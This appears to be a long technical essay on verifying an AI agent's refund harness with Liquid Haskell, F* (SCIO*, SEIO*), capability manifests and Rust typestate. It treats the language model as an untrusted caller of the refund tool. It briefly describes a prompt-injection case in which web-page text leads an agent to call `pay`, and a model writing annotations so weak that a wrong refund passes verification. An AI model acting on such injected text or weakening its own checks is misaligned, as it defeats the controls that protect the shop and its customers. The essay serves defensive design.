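Liquid Haskell turns the two equations into facts about how programs build lists. An empty list has a `paid` of 0, and putting r in front of a list adds r. The solver uses only these facts about `paid` and the fact that equal lists have equal sums. From them it can derive that refunds of 1,000 and 2,000 total 3,000, and the developer can then state the limit in terms of the list.

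Languages with full *dependent types*, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda, go further and allow arbitrary program terms in types, but the programmer often has to supply the proof. Rothgang and colleagues translate Liquid Haskell programs into Rocq, where an integer greater than 5 becomes a pair of the integer and a proof that it is greater than 5. In Liquid Haskell, the same value is a plain integer at run time. Peña describes Liquid Haskell's types as a form of dependent types, restricted to keep inference decidable. When Liquid Haskell can't prove something automatically, programmers can write the proof by hand as an ordinary Haskell function.

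### Libraries and a web framework

Vazou and colleagues applied Liquid Haskell to 39 modules, totaling 10,204 lines, that other people had written for everyday use. These included Haskell's standard list functions and its main libraries for maps, byte strings and text. Depending on the library, the team proved that array accesses stayed in bounds, that search trees stayed in order or that functions returned results of the right size. They wrote 1,652 lines of specifications, plus hints amounting to 4.5 percent of the code, and the complete check took about 37 minutes.

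Liquid Haskell also found a bug in the text library's `mapAccumL`, which replaces each character of a text with another. The function checked that there was room for the old character and then wrote the new one, which can take up twice as much space. A harness could make the same kind of mistake by checking the amount in the model's request and then paying a different amount after a currency conversion.

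The project also exposed a flaw in Liquid Haskell itself. A function that never returns produces no value, so a checker may accept any claim about its result, even that the result is at least 0 and less than 0. From that contradiction, a solver can prove anything, including that a later division by zero is unreachable. In most languages this does no harm, because the program never gets past the endless call. But Haskell evaluates a value only when something needs it, so the program can skip the endless call and crash at the division. Liquid Haskell therefore had to start proving that functions terminate. Of 520 recursive functions in the libraries, Vazou and colleagues had to mark only 18 as possibly non-terminating.

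Five years later, Parker, Vazou and Hicks (2019) studied something closer to an agent harness. Their web application framework, *LWeb*, checks at run time whether a user may read or change each piece of data in a database. They built a formal model of these checks and proved in Liquid Haskell that, if a program finishes, users can learn nothing about data they have no permission to see. Attempting the proof uncovered two real leaks, both of which occurred because the outcome of a security check revealed something about the data it examined. For instance, whether an insertion succeeded could depend on the contents of a protected field, so a user could learn about the field by attempting an insertion.

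LWeb combines runtime tests with a static proof that the tests are sufficient, as the refund requires. But the proof took ten months of on-and-off work and 5,447 lines of code, and Liquid Haskell takes about five hours to check it. Parker and colleagues name unpredictable checking time as the main disadvantage. For example, a Haskell programmer can join two conditions in a function's guard with either a comma or `&&`. Both mean the same thing, but the comma made the compiler's intermediate code, which Liquid Haskell works on, grow exponentially.

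Proving something about everything a user might learn from a database takes far more work than proving one inequality about a balance. The LWeb figures show how much effort the method can require, but they are a poor estimate of the effort condition 2 would take.

### What programmers run into

*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) is a better guide to ordinary programming. Domínguez and Spiwack, who both work at the software company Tweag, argue that SMT solvers belong in everyday programming and not only in formal verification. They test the idea on a common problem in writing compilers, keeping track of which variables are in scope. Their first example is a function that replaces a variable with an expression throughout a piece of code. An earlier library enforced the scoping rules through ingenious use of Haskell's own types. In Liquid Haskell, they could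 enforce the rules by adding a signature and leaving the function's code unchanged.

Their second example, a solver for logical equations, took Liquid Haskell three minutes to check, of which the SMT solver used 11 seconds. The two small examples took 1.5 and 4 seconds in all, of which the SMT solver used 0.03 and 0.04 seconds. Liquid Haskell therefore spent most of the time outside the SMT solver, and Domínguez and Spiwack think its developers can speed up that part.

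Domínguez and Spiwack also ran into 18 bugs and usability problems in the tooling. One bug prevented Liquid Haskell from checking an important signature, so they had to assume it. They wrote in the simplest style of Haskell they could, with few type classes and without several of the language's advanced type features, because more demanding code would probably have caused more trouble. In a post about the March 2025 release, Tweag (2025) says that support for type classes still needs repair and that much of today's Haskell code uses them. Domínguez and Spiwack conclude that the tooling is not ready for widespread use.

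For a refund harness, this suggests verifying a small core. Libraries for JSON and databases rely heavily on type classes, but the balance test and the call to `refund` can go in a few plain functions. Liquid Haskell allows this split because functions with refined signatures can call functions without them, and vice versa.

In *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types*, Gamboa, Reese and colleagues (2025) asked why so few programmers use liquid types. In sessions of up to two hours, they watched 12 developers new to Liquid Haskell work through a short tutorial and a queue-building exercise. They also interviewed seven experienced users about their own projects. They identified nine barriers, ranging from installation to the limits of the solver.

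All seven experienced users complained about error messages. One gave the example "5 is not less than 4", which is true but doesn't help find the mistake. Six of the newcomers typed round brackets where the tool expected curly ones, and the resulting message cited a minus sign as the problem and named an internal part of the parser. *Refinement Type Refutations* (Webbers, von Gleissenthall and Jhala, 2024) presents a partial remedy, a tool called HayStack that looks for a counterexample when a check fails. It succeeded on 99.7 percent of the benchmark programs. For the weakened refund test, a counterexample would be the order of 8,000 cents with 3,000 refunded and a request for 6,000. The benchmarks measure how often the tool finds such values, not whether programmers then fix their code faster.

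The cases in which the check passed but should not have reassured anyone are more worrying for a refund tool. One newcomer, asked to specify a function that removes an element from a queue, wrote only that the queue becomes shorter. The exact condition is that it becomes shorter by one, and code that discarded half the queue would satisfy the weaker version. An experienced user introduced a measure that made every property in the program pass. The measure contradicted another function, which allowed the solver to prove any property at all.

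The study is small, and Gamboa and colleagues warn against using its counts to estimate how common each problem is. The tutorial used an older version of Liquid Haskell, and most developers don't build queues at work. Still, the experienced users had trouble with the same things as the newcomers, so practice alone does not seem to remove the barriers. One experienced user had seen colleagues use liquid types only for light checks on the inputs and outputs of functions, and the refund limit is a check of that kind.

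### Annotations written by language models

If much of the work lies in writing annotations, language models can do some of it. Domínguez and Spiwack report that AI code completion largely wrote one of their proofs. *Neurosymbolic Modular Refinement Type Inference* (Sakkas, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) presents LHC, a tool that automates the whole task. A language model proposes refinement types for the functions in a package, and Liquid Haskell checks them. On three Haskell packages that experts had needed days to weeks to annotate, LHC produced types for up to 94 percent of the functions. LHC used a model with three billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

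The division of labor suits language models well because Liquid Haskell rejects a type that the code doesn't satisfy, and the model can try again. But it accepts a type that is too weak, as long as the code satisfies it. Suppose a model writes both the harness and its annotations, and limits the refund to `total o` in both. The check succeeds, and the harness will refund 8,000 cents on an order with 5,000 left. Someone who knows the shop's rules still has to read the signature of `refund`, which is only a few lines long and so much easier to review than the code it governs.

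### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof in Liquid Haskell depends on GHC, Liquid Haskell's translation into formulas, and the SMT solver, and a bug in any of them could let a faulty program through. Domínguez and Spiwack found a problem in the widely used solver Z3 during their study. Rothgang and colleagues built Lava, which translates a verified program into Rocq, where a separate system checks the proof again. So far they have tried it on eight programs, and it supports only part of the language.

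The proof also depends on the facts the harness starts with. Liquid Haskell can't check a database library, so the programmer uses `assume` to declare what the library returns. The `Order` type requires `refunded` to be zero or more. If the programmer assumes this of every row, but the shop's accounting system stores refunds as negative numbers, the harness calculates a balance of 8,000 − (−3,000) = 11,000 cents. The proof still succeeds, and the harness can pay out more than the whole order. Testing each row as it comes in would be safer than assuming it is valid.

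*To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) notes another mismatch: Liquid Haskell treats Haskell's `Int` as an unbounded integer. A real `Int` usually has 64 bits. Suppose a programmer writes the balance test as `amount + refunded order <= total order`. With unbounded integers, this is equivalent to the earlier test, and the solver accepts it. If the model's tool call then contains an amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 cents, the largest 64-bit integer, the sum overflows to a negative number. That is less than 8,000, so the test succeeds and the harness tries to pay. Haskell's `Integer` type, which has no upper limit, avoids the problem, as does a sensible maximum in the schema.

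Finally, refinements do not solve the problem of stale values. A developer can make `refund` return an updated order:

```haskell
{-@ refund :: o:Order
           -> a:{v:Int | 0 < v && v <= total o - refunded o}
           -> IO {n:Order | total n == total o
                         && refunded n == refunded o + a} @-}
```

After a refund of 4,000 cents, the new order has 1,000 left. If the harness uses it for a second refund of 4,000, Liquid Haskell reports an error. But the programmer can still use the old order, which the solver treats as having 5,000 cents left. Two refunds of 4,000 on the old order therefore both pass, and the shop has refunded 11,000 cents on an order of 8,000.

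Domínguez and Spiwack had the same difficulty with their scoping rules. When they deliberately left out the compiler's required step of renaming a variable before adding it to the scope, Liquid Haskell reported no error. The rule was about the order of operations, which they call a temporal invariant, but their refinements described only sets of variables. They solved this by hiding the scope behind an abstract type, so that variables could be added only through a function that checked for a clash and renamed the variable if necessary. A refund harness can do the same by hiding the balance behind a function that checks and updates it in one transaction.

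## F* and preconditions on a caller that cannot be checked

In Liquid Haskell, two refunds of 4,000 cents on the same outdated order both passed, because the types described an order and an amount but not what the program had already done. Condition 4, that the agent verified the customer's identity first, also concerns earlier events. F*, a programming language developed mainly at Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria, can put both rules into the type of `refund`. Every caller must then satisfy them, and F* can check this for callers written in F* but not for a language model.

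### A refund type that mentions the past

An F* function type can include a precondition, a *postcondition* that must hold when the function returns, and an *effect*, which describes what the function does besides returning a value, such as writing files or changing memory. As in Liquid Haskell, an SMT solver completes most of the proofs, and programmers can write the rest by hand.

Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F*, defined an effect called `MIO` for programs that perform input and output. Each operation, such as reading a file, adds an event to a list called the *trace*. A precondition can refer to all events before the call, and a postcondition can also refer to the events that the call itself produced. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the refund tool could have this type:

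```fstar
val refund :
  o:order ->
  amount:int{0 < amount /\ amount <= o.total - o.refunded} ->
  MIO (either unit err)
    (requires (fun h -> verified o.customer h /\ current o h))
    (ensures  (fun h r lt -> Inl? r ==> lt == [EPay o.id amount]))
```

Here `h` is the trace before the call, `lt` is the list of events during the call, and `r` is the result. The last line means that if `refund` reports success, it made exactly one payment, of that amount and on that order. The amount has the same refinement as in Liquid Haskell. The `requires` line is new, and its first half is an ordinary function that searches the trace:

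```fstar
let rec verified (c:customer_id) (h:trace) : bool =
  match h with
  | [] -> false
  | EVerified c' :: earlier -> c' = c || verified c earlier
  | _ :: earlier -> verified c earlier
```

F* checks the harness before the program runs, so the complete trace isn't available yet. Andrici and colleagues therefore put the newest event first in the trace. After a successful identity check, the trace is `EVerified c` followed by some unknown `h`, and the solver can prove from the first event alone that `verified` is true.

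The second half, `current o h`, holds if `o` is the result of the program's latest read of that order and the program has paid nothing on it since. After a refund, the newest event is a payment, so F* rejects another refund with the old `o`, and the program has to read the order again.

However, the trace contains only this program's events. It doesn't include a refund that an employee issues through other software, so the database still has to check and update the balance in one step.

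### When the caller is not written in F*

To run an F* program, developers usually translate it into OCaml or C, a step called *extraction*. Extraction normally erases the specifications, so `refund` becomes a function that takes an order and an integer. This is safe if all the callers are F* code, because F* has already checked their calls. But OCaml code can call `refund` for 6,000 cents on an order with 5,000 left, without verifying anybody, and the OCaml compiler will accept the call. The proofs about `refund` don't cover such a call, because they assume that its preconditions hold.

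Andrici and colleagues built a framework called SCIO* to close this gap. Their main example is a small web server, verified in F* to answer every request. For each request it calls a *handler*, which someone else wrote and nobody verified. The handler receives the request and a function `send` for replying. Its F* type contains everything the server's proof assumes about it:

- It calls `send` only with a valid HTTP response, and only if nobody has answered the request yet.
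- When it reports success, it has answered the client.
- It opens files only in one folder and never writes to the network itself.

A hostile handler can violate all of these, so SCIO* has to turn them into runtime checks.

The compiler first adds *contracts*, which are tests that run whenever control passes between the server and the handler. It wraps `send` in a function that returns an error if the response is invalid or the client already has one. It also adds a test that runs when the handler returns. One of the hostile handlers that Andrici and colleagues wrote does nothing and reports success. The second test detects that the handler sent no response and changes the success into an error. The server then sends the client an HTTP error, which meets the proof's requirement that the client get a response.

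Some of these tests depend on earlier events, such as whether the client already has an answer. SCIO* therefore has a *monitor* that records input and output as the program runs. The monitor need not store the whole trace, which would grow without limit. For the web server, it keeps lists of the files the handler has opened and the clients that have received an answer, plus a flag for whether the current request has been answered. The programmer chooses what to keep, and F* checks that it is enough to decide the tests. A refund harness could keep the set of verified customers and the latest version of each order it has read.

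Checking the handler when it returns is too late to enforce the rule about files, because it may already have read the password file and sent the contents to someone. SCIO* therefore gives the handler its own input and output library, which checks each operation against a policy before performing it. The library blocked other hostile handlers that tried to open `/etc/passwd`, write to the client without using `send`, or open a network socket.

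The handler's type prevents it from bypassing this library by calling the ordinary operations. The handler has to work for every setting of a flag that controls which operations are available, including the setting that allows none, so it can use only the operations in the library it receives. Noonan's library similarly required callers to supply a function that works for any name.

SCIO* adds no tests in the other direction, when the server passes a request to the handler, because F* has already proved that the request is valid.

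### What the theorem guarantees

Andrici and colleagues proved in F* that these checks are sufficient. Let P be the verified program, P↓ its compiled form with the contracts added, and C any untrusted code that fits the interface. Write C[P↓] for the two linked together, beh for the set of traces and results that a program can produce, and ψ for the postcondition of P. Then

beh(C[P↓]) ⊆ ψ

for every P and every C. The web server answers every request, whatever the handler does. A second theorem covers a much broader class of security properties, including secrecy. Roughly, untrusted code can do no more harm to the compiled program than it could have done to the original F* program if it had been written in F* too.

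In the theorem, "any untrusted code" means code in a small subset of F* that always terminates and whose only effect is input and output. The team extracted the server to OCaml to run it, a step the theorem does not cover. The checks still blocked the hostile handlers in the OCaml version.

In the web server example, the verified program starts first and calls the untrusted code when it needs it. With an agent it is closer to the reverse, since the model decides which tool to call and when. SCIO* supports this arrangement too, and contracts still test the precondition each time untrusted code calls a verified function. But the theorem about the whole run becomes weaker:

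beh(C[P↓]) ⊆ Σ

Here Σ is the policy on individual operations. The verified program no longer controls the run, so its postcondition can't describe the whole run. For instance, nobody can prove that a customer with a valid claim will get a refund, because the model may never call the tool.

Most of the refund rules still hold after this change because they forbid actions. The policy can state that only the verified program makes payments, and only after verifying the customer. Andrici and colleagues give a similar example in which untrusted code has control but cannot perform any operation until the verified program has logged it. If the harness runs the conversation loop itself, a little more can be proved, such as that every tool call gets either a result or an error.

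### Specifications that cannot become checks

In SCIO*, the programmer supplies the test for each assumption, and F* verifies that passing the test implies the assumption. For simple cases, F* can find the test by itself. For the web server, F* proved three of the four necessary facts automatically and needed help with the fourth. An F* specification is a logical statement, and there may be no test for it that a program can run. Andrici and colleagues note that some assumptions have no test that is both precise and fast enough, so developers have to decide which assumptions to make.

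A shop might want the model to offer the same refund to two customers whose cases differ only in their names. This fairness rule can be stated clearly in logic, but a monitor can't check it, because the rule compares two conversations and the monitor has a record of only the one that took place. The harness could run the model again with another name and compare the answers, but each extra run would test only one alternative.

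Failed checks can also leak information through the errors they return. SCIO* returns an error to the untrusted code instead of stopping the program, since a web server that crashed at every bad call would be useless. If a refund tool returns one error for orders that do not exist and another for orders that belong to someone else, a user can get the model to try order numbers until it finds real ones. `findOwnedOrder` avoids this by treating both cases alike.

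### Memory that both sides can change

SCIO* deals with input and output, but programs in the same process can also share memory. Suppose the harness checks that 5,000 cents are left, then passes its order record to a third-party plugin that estimates fraud risk. If the plugin can write to the record, it can set `refunded` to zero during the call, and the harness can no longer rely on its check.

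F* must account for this possibility when it verifies the harness. Unless it can determine which parts of memory the plugin can reach, it must assume that the call may have changed any of them. *SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) shows why working this out by hand is hard. In its example, a program gives a library a reference (a pointer to a changeable value) and later makes that reference point to a new number. The library can now change that number too, although the program never passed it to the library.

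The SecRef* framework labels references. A new reference is *private*, and the programmer can permanently make it *shareable*. Only shareable references may be passed to unverified code, and they may point only to other shareable references, which rules out the accident in the example. Proofs in F* can then rely on private data staying the same during any call to unverified code. The labels are used only in the proof and are not present in the running program.

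SecRef* also uses contracts for shared data. In one example, an autograder runs a student's sorting function on a shared list. When the function returns, the contract checks whether the list is sorted, has no cycles and contains the same values as before. The grade is private, so the student's function cannot change it.

*SecRef* (2025) also has a label for data that unverified code can change only by calling a verified function. The verified code can add a rule about how such data may change, for example that a counter never goes down. The same rule could apply to the amount already refunded on an order, and F* could then prove that no sequence of tool calls reduces it.

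All this assumes that unverified code cannot forge references, but a plugin written in C could. A model that only emits JSON has no references to the harness's memory. SecRef* therefore matters for plugins and for model-written code that the harness runs in its own process.

### Parsers for messages nobody trusts

Code verified in F* is already widely used. Andrici and colleagues mention projects that became part of Firefox, Linux and Windows. The project closest to the refund problem is EverParse, which generates parsers for binary messages. A developer describes a message format, including conditions such as a length field matching the data after it. EverParse then produces C code and a proof that the code stays within the message's memory and accepts only messages that fit the description.

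Microsoft uses these parsers in the Windows kernel for Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. A virtual machine may belong to an attacker, so the host has to treat its messages as untrusted, much as a harness treats a model's tool calls. If the virtual machine shares the memory that holds the message, it could change the length field after the parser has checked it. EverParse also proves that the parser never reads the same data twice, so such a change cannot affect the parser.

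A tool-call parser with the same kind of proof would ensure that the harness receives 5,000 when the model writes `5000`, and that malformed input can't crash it. The harness would still have to look up the balance.

### Two attempts with AI agents

Several of the people behind SCIO* have since applied the approach to AI agents in *Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026). The running example is a verified wrapper for an unverified agent whose task is to edit a file. The wrapper reads the file, runs the agent, reads the file again and passes both versions to a function called `validate`. The paper proves that if the wrapper reports success, the new contents pass `validate`, whatever the agent did. Its new framework, SEIO*, preserves this guarantee when it extracts the wrapper to a simple programming language, which partly closes the gap that SCIO* left at extraction.

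The guarantee depends on what `validate` tests. In the experiment, it tested whether the new contents were identical to the task description. The agents were short programs in the same simple language, not language models. The wrapper also checks only one file, and only after the agent has finished, so an agent could write the correct contents and still damage another file. For refunds, checking afterward would be too late, since the shop can't easily take the money back.

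The project suggests that proofs in F* are becoming less work to write. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 75 of the more than 900 definitions in the formal development, mostly complete proofs of statements that the researchers had written. The longest proofs were over 200 lines.

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, puts a type on the tool call itself. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts for an agent, and its manifest M lists the kinds of action it may take, such as reading files or making payments. Metere calls these kinds capabilities. In Metere's scheme, every tool call e goes through one function with this type:

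dispatch : {e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps} → Result

An envelope is a tool call, and cap(e) is the capability it needs. Metere proves that if `dispatch` passes the type checker, no call outside the manifest can reach the underlying system, regardless of what the model does. The proof also assumes that every call goes through `dispatch`, which someone has to confirm by inspecting the code or using a separate tool.

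Metere describes the forbidden call as a compile-time error. An attacker might plant text in a web page that persuades a search agent to call `pay`, and on Metere's account the types exclude this call before any runtime gate examines it. But no compiler is running when the model writes `pay`. The harness receives an envelope with unknown contents, and the type checker will not let it pass that envelope to `dispatch` without a test:

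```fstar
let handle m e =
  if mem (cap e) m.caps
  then dispatch m e
  else Inr Not_declared
```

The test in the second line stops the attack. The type only ensures that the harness cannot skip the test, as with the balance test in Liquid Haskell.

Metere's released software uses no refinement type checker. It is a JavaScript function that throws a `RefinementError` if the capability is missing from the manifest. It blocks the same calls as a version checked with refinement types would, but if a later programmer deletes the check, only a test or a reviewer would notice. The difference is modest for one short function that every call goes through, and Metere's suite of 53 tests includes this case. The difference grows when many tools have their own conditions and different people maintain them.

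Metere also advises developers not to keep both a type-level guarantee and a runtime check of the same condition, since one of them is redundant. That is sound advice inside a verified program, but it could be dangerous at the boundary with a model, where the type-level guarantee depends on the runtime check. A developer who removed the check and then switched off the type checker, or extracted the code without contracts, would have no protection left.

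The condition is also coarse. If the customer-service agent's manifest includes payments, a refund of 6,000 cents on someone else's order satisfies it. Metere's type determines whether an agent may use `refund` at all, and the seven conditions apply only to agents that may use it.

### What a precondition can secure

These systems differ a good deal, but they run into the same limit, which follows from a short argument:

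1. A precondition protects a function only if someone establishes it before the function runs.
2. An untrusted caller does not establish anything. Whatever it asserts is one more input that may be false.
3. The harness therefore has to establish the precondition itself, by running a test when the call arrives.
4. A test can use only the data that the harness holds at that moment, including data it can fetch.

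So against an untrusted caller, a precondition secures only what the harness can decide from data it holds.

An untrusted caller can supply a proof, which is a possible objection to the second premise. Programmers have known since the 1990s how to ship code with a proof that a computer can check, and Metere uses the idea for skills. An agent that submits a whole program could include a proof too. But the proof would then also be data, which the harness accepts only after checking it. A proof that 5,000 is at most the balance also depends on the balance itself, which the harness can't let the model supply.

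The harness can take the customer's ID from the session and the original card from the order, so that the model never supplies them. This fits the argument too, since the harness is again using data it holds.

The argument does not make the data true. For each condition on the refund, something remains open even after the check succeeds:

| Condition | Data that decides it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
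| 1. Positive whole number of cents | the amount in the call | whether the model meant cents or dollars |
| 2. Within the balance | the order's total and refunds, read in the same step as the update | refunds that nobody entered in the database |
| 3. Customer's own order | the order's row and the session's customer ID | whether the right person is using the session |
| 4. Identity verified first | a record of a successful identity check | whether an impostor could pass that check |
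| 5. Permitted destination | the original payment method and the customer's gift cards | whether the old card still works |
| 6. Customer agreed | a click on a confirmation of this refund | whether the customer read and understood it |
| 7. What the customer wants and needs | none that settles it | nearly everything |

Condition 4 requires care about who creates the record. Suppose the harness offers the model a tool `mark_verified(customer_id)`. Each call adds an event to the trace, the function `verified` finds it, and the precondition of `refund` holds. All the proofs succeed, although the only evidence that the customer was verified is the model's call. The tool should instead take the code that the shop sent to the customer's phone, compare it with the one on file, and record the event only if they match. SCIO* marks each event as caused by the verified program or by the untrusted code,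 but this mark alone would not expose the problem with `mark_verified`, because the verified program writes the event in both designs. A reviewer has to check what the program tested before it wrote the event.

For condition 6, F* can prove that no payment happens without a click on a matching confirmation. Someone still has to judge whether a click is good enough evidence of agreement, and Metere notes that a person may approve a request under pressure or because somebody deceived them.

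A developer could treat condition 7 the same way, by requiring the customer to choose "refund" from a menu that also offers a replacement. The harness would then record the choice, but a customer who had misread the bill would also choose "refund".

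## Typestate and the evidence from Rust

F* can put the identity check into the type of `refund` because its preconditions can search a trace of past events, but few companies write their harnesses in F*. Rust, which runs many web services, has no traces or preconditions. If the programmer uses *typestate*, though, the Rust compiler can still reject code that pays a refund before checking the customer's identity. With typestate, the operations allowed on an object depend on its state, which the compiler tracks.

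### Operations in a legal order

Typestate comes from IBM's Watson research laboratory. Strom's 1983 paper, *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security*, described it as part of a language called NIL, and in 1986 Strom and Shaula Yemini published the paper that researchers usually cite for it. An ordinary type determines which operations a file supports, such as reading and closing, but it doesn't stop a program from reading the file after closing it.

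Strom's main example is a message that a program allocates, fills in and sends from one process to another. NIL gives every type a small state diagram showing which operations are legal in each state and which state they lead to. A message with two fields can be uninitialized, empty, filled in only the first field, filled in only the second, or complete. Only a complete message can be sent, and sending it makes the variable uninitialized again.

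The compiler treats every variable as uninitialized at the start and works out its state after each statement. It rejects any operation that the current state doesn't allow, so a program that sends the same message twice does not compile. It also rejects a program if a variable could be in different states when two branches rejoin.

Refinement types, by contrast, state facts about values, such as that the number 4,000 is positive, which holds wherever the program passes it. A conversation with a customer can change from unverified to verified between one line and the next. Typestate tracks such changes but doesn't check arithmetic, so the limit of 5,000 cents still needs a refinement or a runtime check. *Session types* describe the order of messages between two or more communicating programs, and a compiler uses them to check that each program follows that order.

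### A refund session

Rust has no typestate feature, but programmers can build one from ordinary types. The refund needs a session with three states:

```rust
// session.rs
pub struct Unverified;
pub struct Verified;
pub struct Confirmed { order: OwnedOrder, amount: u64 }

pub struct Session<S> { customer: CustomerId, state: S }

impl Session<Unverified> {
    pub fn verify(self, code: &str)
        -> Result<Session<Verified>, Session<Unverified>> {
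        if code_matches(&self.customer, code) {
            Ok(Session { customer: self.customer, state: Verified })
        } else {
            Err(self)
        }
    }
}

impl Session<Verified> {
    pub fn confirm(self, order: OwnedOrder, amount: u64, click: Click)
        -> Result<Session<Confirmed>, Session<Verified>> {
        if click.matches(&order, amount) {
            let state = Confirmed { order, amount };
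            Ok(Session { customer: self.customer, state })
        } else {
            Err(self)
        }
    }
}

impl Session<Confirmed> {
    pub fn refund(self) -> (Session<Verified>, PaymentResult) {
        let result = pay(&self.state.order, self.state.amount);
        (Session { customer: self.customer, state: Verified }, result)
    }
}
```

The `S` in `Session<S>` stands for the current state, and each `impl` block adds methods for one state only. A new session has the type `Session<Unverified>`, which has a `verify` method but no `refund` method, so calling `refund` on it causes a compile error. Code in other files can't construct a verified session directly, because the fields of `Session` are private and the public constructor, omitted here, returns an unverified one.

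The `Confirmed` state contains the order and amount that the customer clicked on, and `refund` takes no other arguments, so the harness can't get a click for 3,000 cents and then pay 5,000.

This guarantees the ordering in conditions 4 and 6, as long as the harness makes payments only through this file. In any harness that compiles, a successful identity check comes before every confirmation, and a matching click comes before every refund. The compiler doesn't determine what counts as a successful check, though, so `session.rs` needs the same careful review as any smart constructor. The compiler also doesn't constrain the model, which can request a refund at any point in the conversation.

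### Why the old session has to disappear

Each method above takes `self`, the session itself, and not a reference to it. In Rust every value has one owner, and passing a value to a function transfers ownership. After that, the compiler rejects any use of the old variable:

```rust
let (session, result) = confirmed.refund();
let (session, result) = confirmed.refund(); // error: use of moved value
```

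A TypeScript programmer could define the same three states, but `confirmed` would remain usable after the first line. Both calls would compile, and the harness could issue two refunds for one click.

Strom had the same problem with pointers. If two variables refer to one message, the program can send it through the first while the compiler still treats the second as complete. NIL therefore hid pointers from the programmer, and sending a message took it away from the sender. The alternatives were to copy every message, which is slow, or to let sender and receiver share it, so that both might try to discard it. Strom thought neither typestate nor the removal of pointers would be useful for security without the other.

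Early versions of Rust included typestate as a language feature. According to *Typestates in Rust* (2018), the developers dropped it long before version 1.0, but programmers can still get its effect with the language's ordinary features.

The protection has gaps. If a developer derives Rust's `Clone` trait for `Session`, the harness can copy a confirmed session and pay twice. Ownership also limits a program to using a value at most once but doesn't require it to use the value at all, so a harness can discard a confirmed session without making the payment the customer approved.

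### Rust in practice

Typestate is common in microcontroller code, and Rust Embedded's *Typestate Programming* teaches the technique. Many hardware libraries give a pin one type when it is an input and another when it is an output, so a program that tries to set the voltage of an input pin does not compile.

The web framework Rocket applies related ideas to security. Its author presented it in a Stanford CS242 lecture as a way to prevent access-control violations at compile time. A function that serves an administrator's page can require an `AdminUser` value, and Rocket runs the function only if a check on the request has produced one. This is closer to a smart constructor than to typestate, since the value records that a check passed and does not change state. Pin libraries and Rocket show that the approach is practical, but not how many errors it prevents.

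*Safety in an unsafe world* (Alden, 2024) reports on a talk by Joshua Liebow-Feeser, who for four years led the development of Netstack3, the network stack for Google's Fuchsia operating system. Netstack3 took about 60 developer-years. The team ran it full time on 60 devices for eleven months and found three bugs, where Liebow-Feeser would have expected "mountains". He credited the team's practice of putting as many rules as possible into the types.

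One of those rules prevents *deadlock*, in which two threads each hold a lock that the other is waiting for. Threads can't deadlock in this way if they all take locks in the same order, but Netstack3 has 77 locks spread over thousands of lines. The team gave each lock its own type and declared which locks may follow which. To take a lock, code must present a context object whose type records the lock it took last. It receives a new context that permits only later locks, and it can't use the old context until it releases the lock. If the declarations contain a cycle, the program does not compile. None of this checking remains in the compiled program, so it adds no overhead at run time.

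The count of three bugs is striking, but it comes from the project's own leader and has no control group. The predecessor, written in Go, had many deadlocks, but Fuchsia's *Netstack3* explains that another team built it with different goals and did not originally design it to run on real devices or act as a router. *From Safety in an Unsafe World at RustConf 2024* (Liebow-Feeser, writing as joshlf, 2024) adds that about 90 percent of Netstack3 is independent of the operating system. That separation probably makes the code easier to test and could account for some of the result.

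Readers of Alden's report also disagreed about whether the types were worth the added complexity. One Rust developer found the locking code nearly unreadable and preferred lockdep, a Linux tool that monitors locks at run time and can report a bad order before a deadlock happens. Another replied that lockdep works only if each lock is taken at least once, whereas the types also cover code that no test reaches, including code written by outsiders. Similarly, a few tests might catch most ordering mistakes in a refund harness with three states and one payment function, but types become more valuable as more people add tools.

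In *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications*, a bachelor's thesis from July, Heuer (2026) studied code much closer to a refund harness. Heuer rewrote three components of the software that runs the German online retailer OTTO. Heuer applied typestate to two of them, one that updates the status of returned orders and one that decides which special offer to show a customer. The offer logic was originally in a single 103-line function. The third got a *newtype*, Rust's equivalent of a branded type, with a smart constructor.

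In the offer component, the main function's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through it, fell from 17 to 3, though much of that complexity moved into smaller functions. In the returns component, complexity stayed about the same or rose slightly. Heuer found no meaningful change in any component's speed.

Four experienced OTTO developers reviewed the results, and all found both typestate components easier to test, because a test of one step no longer has to simulate the databases and services that other steps use. They disagreed about the offer component's readability. Two thought its new version was much better at preventing errors, since the compiler now enforces the order of the steps, and the other two saw no significant change. All four thought the returns component had become less error-prone.

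The extra code was the main complaint. One step went from three lines to eleven. Heuer also had to leave one function outside the new structure because a second handler, with different states, depended on it. One developer thought that typestate pays off when a process has many branches and that both components were too linear to justify it. The newtype, by contrast, took little work and brought improvements in almost every respect.

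Heuer both wrote the new versions and conducted the interviews, and the thesis does not compare bug counts between the old and new versions. It is better evidence of typestate's drawbacks than of the bugs it prevents. For a refund harness, it suggests using smart constructors widely and typestate only for the few steps where order matters.

### Twenty programmers and an auction

A controlled comparison exists for Obsidian, a language for *smart contracts*, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Obsidian combines typestate with ownership. A variable of type `Auction@Open` refers to an auction that is open for bids, and every *asset*, such as a sum of money, has exactly one owning reference. Obsidian is stricter than Rust about assets. The compiler reports an error if an owning reference goes out of scope while it still holds an asset, unless the programmer explicitly gave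 it up with the `disown` operator.

In *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020), Coblenz, Aldrich and colleagues recruited 20 people from their university community and randomly assigned each to Obsidian or to Solidity, the dominant language for smart contracts. After about 90 minutes of training, the participants worked on up to three tasks.

| Task | Obsidian | Solidity |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an auction program that returns losing bids | 7 of 10 correct | 2 of 10 correct |
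| Fix a security flaw in a prescription program | 7 of 10 correct | 2 of 10 correct |
| Write a casino program | 0 correct of 5 who had time | 1 correct of 8 who had time |

In the auction, an Obsidian programmer who forgets to return a losing bid gets a compile error, because the money still has an owner. Solidity stores the bid as a number in a table, so the program compiles whether or not the code updates it.

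The casino task went worse. Four of the five Obsidian participants wrote programs that compiled, but all four misused `disown` in ways that lost assets. Half of the eight Solidity participants also lost assets or created them from nothing. Programmers in a hurry may use `disown` to silence the compiler, as they do with casts in TypeScript.

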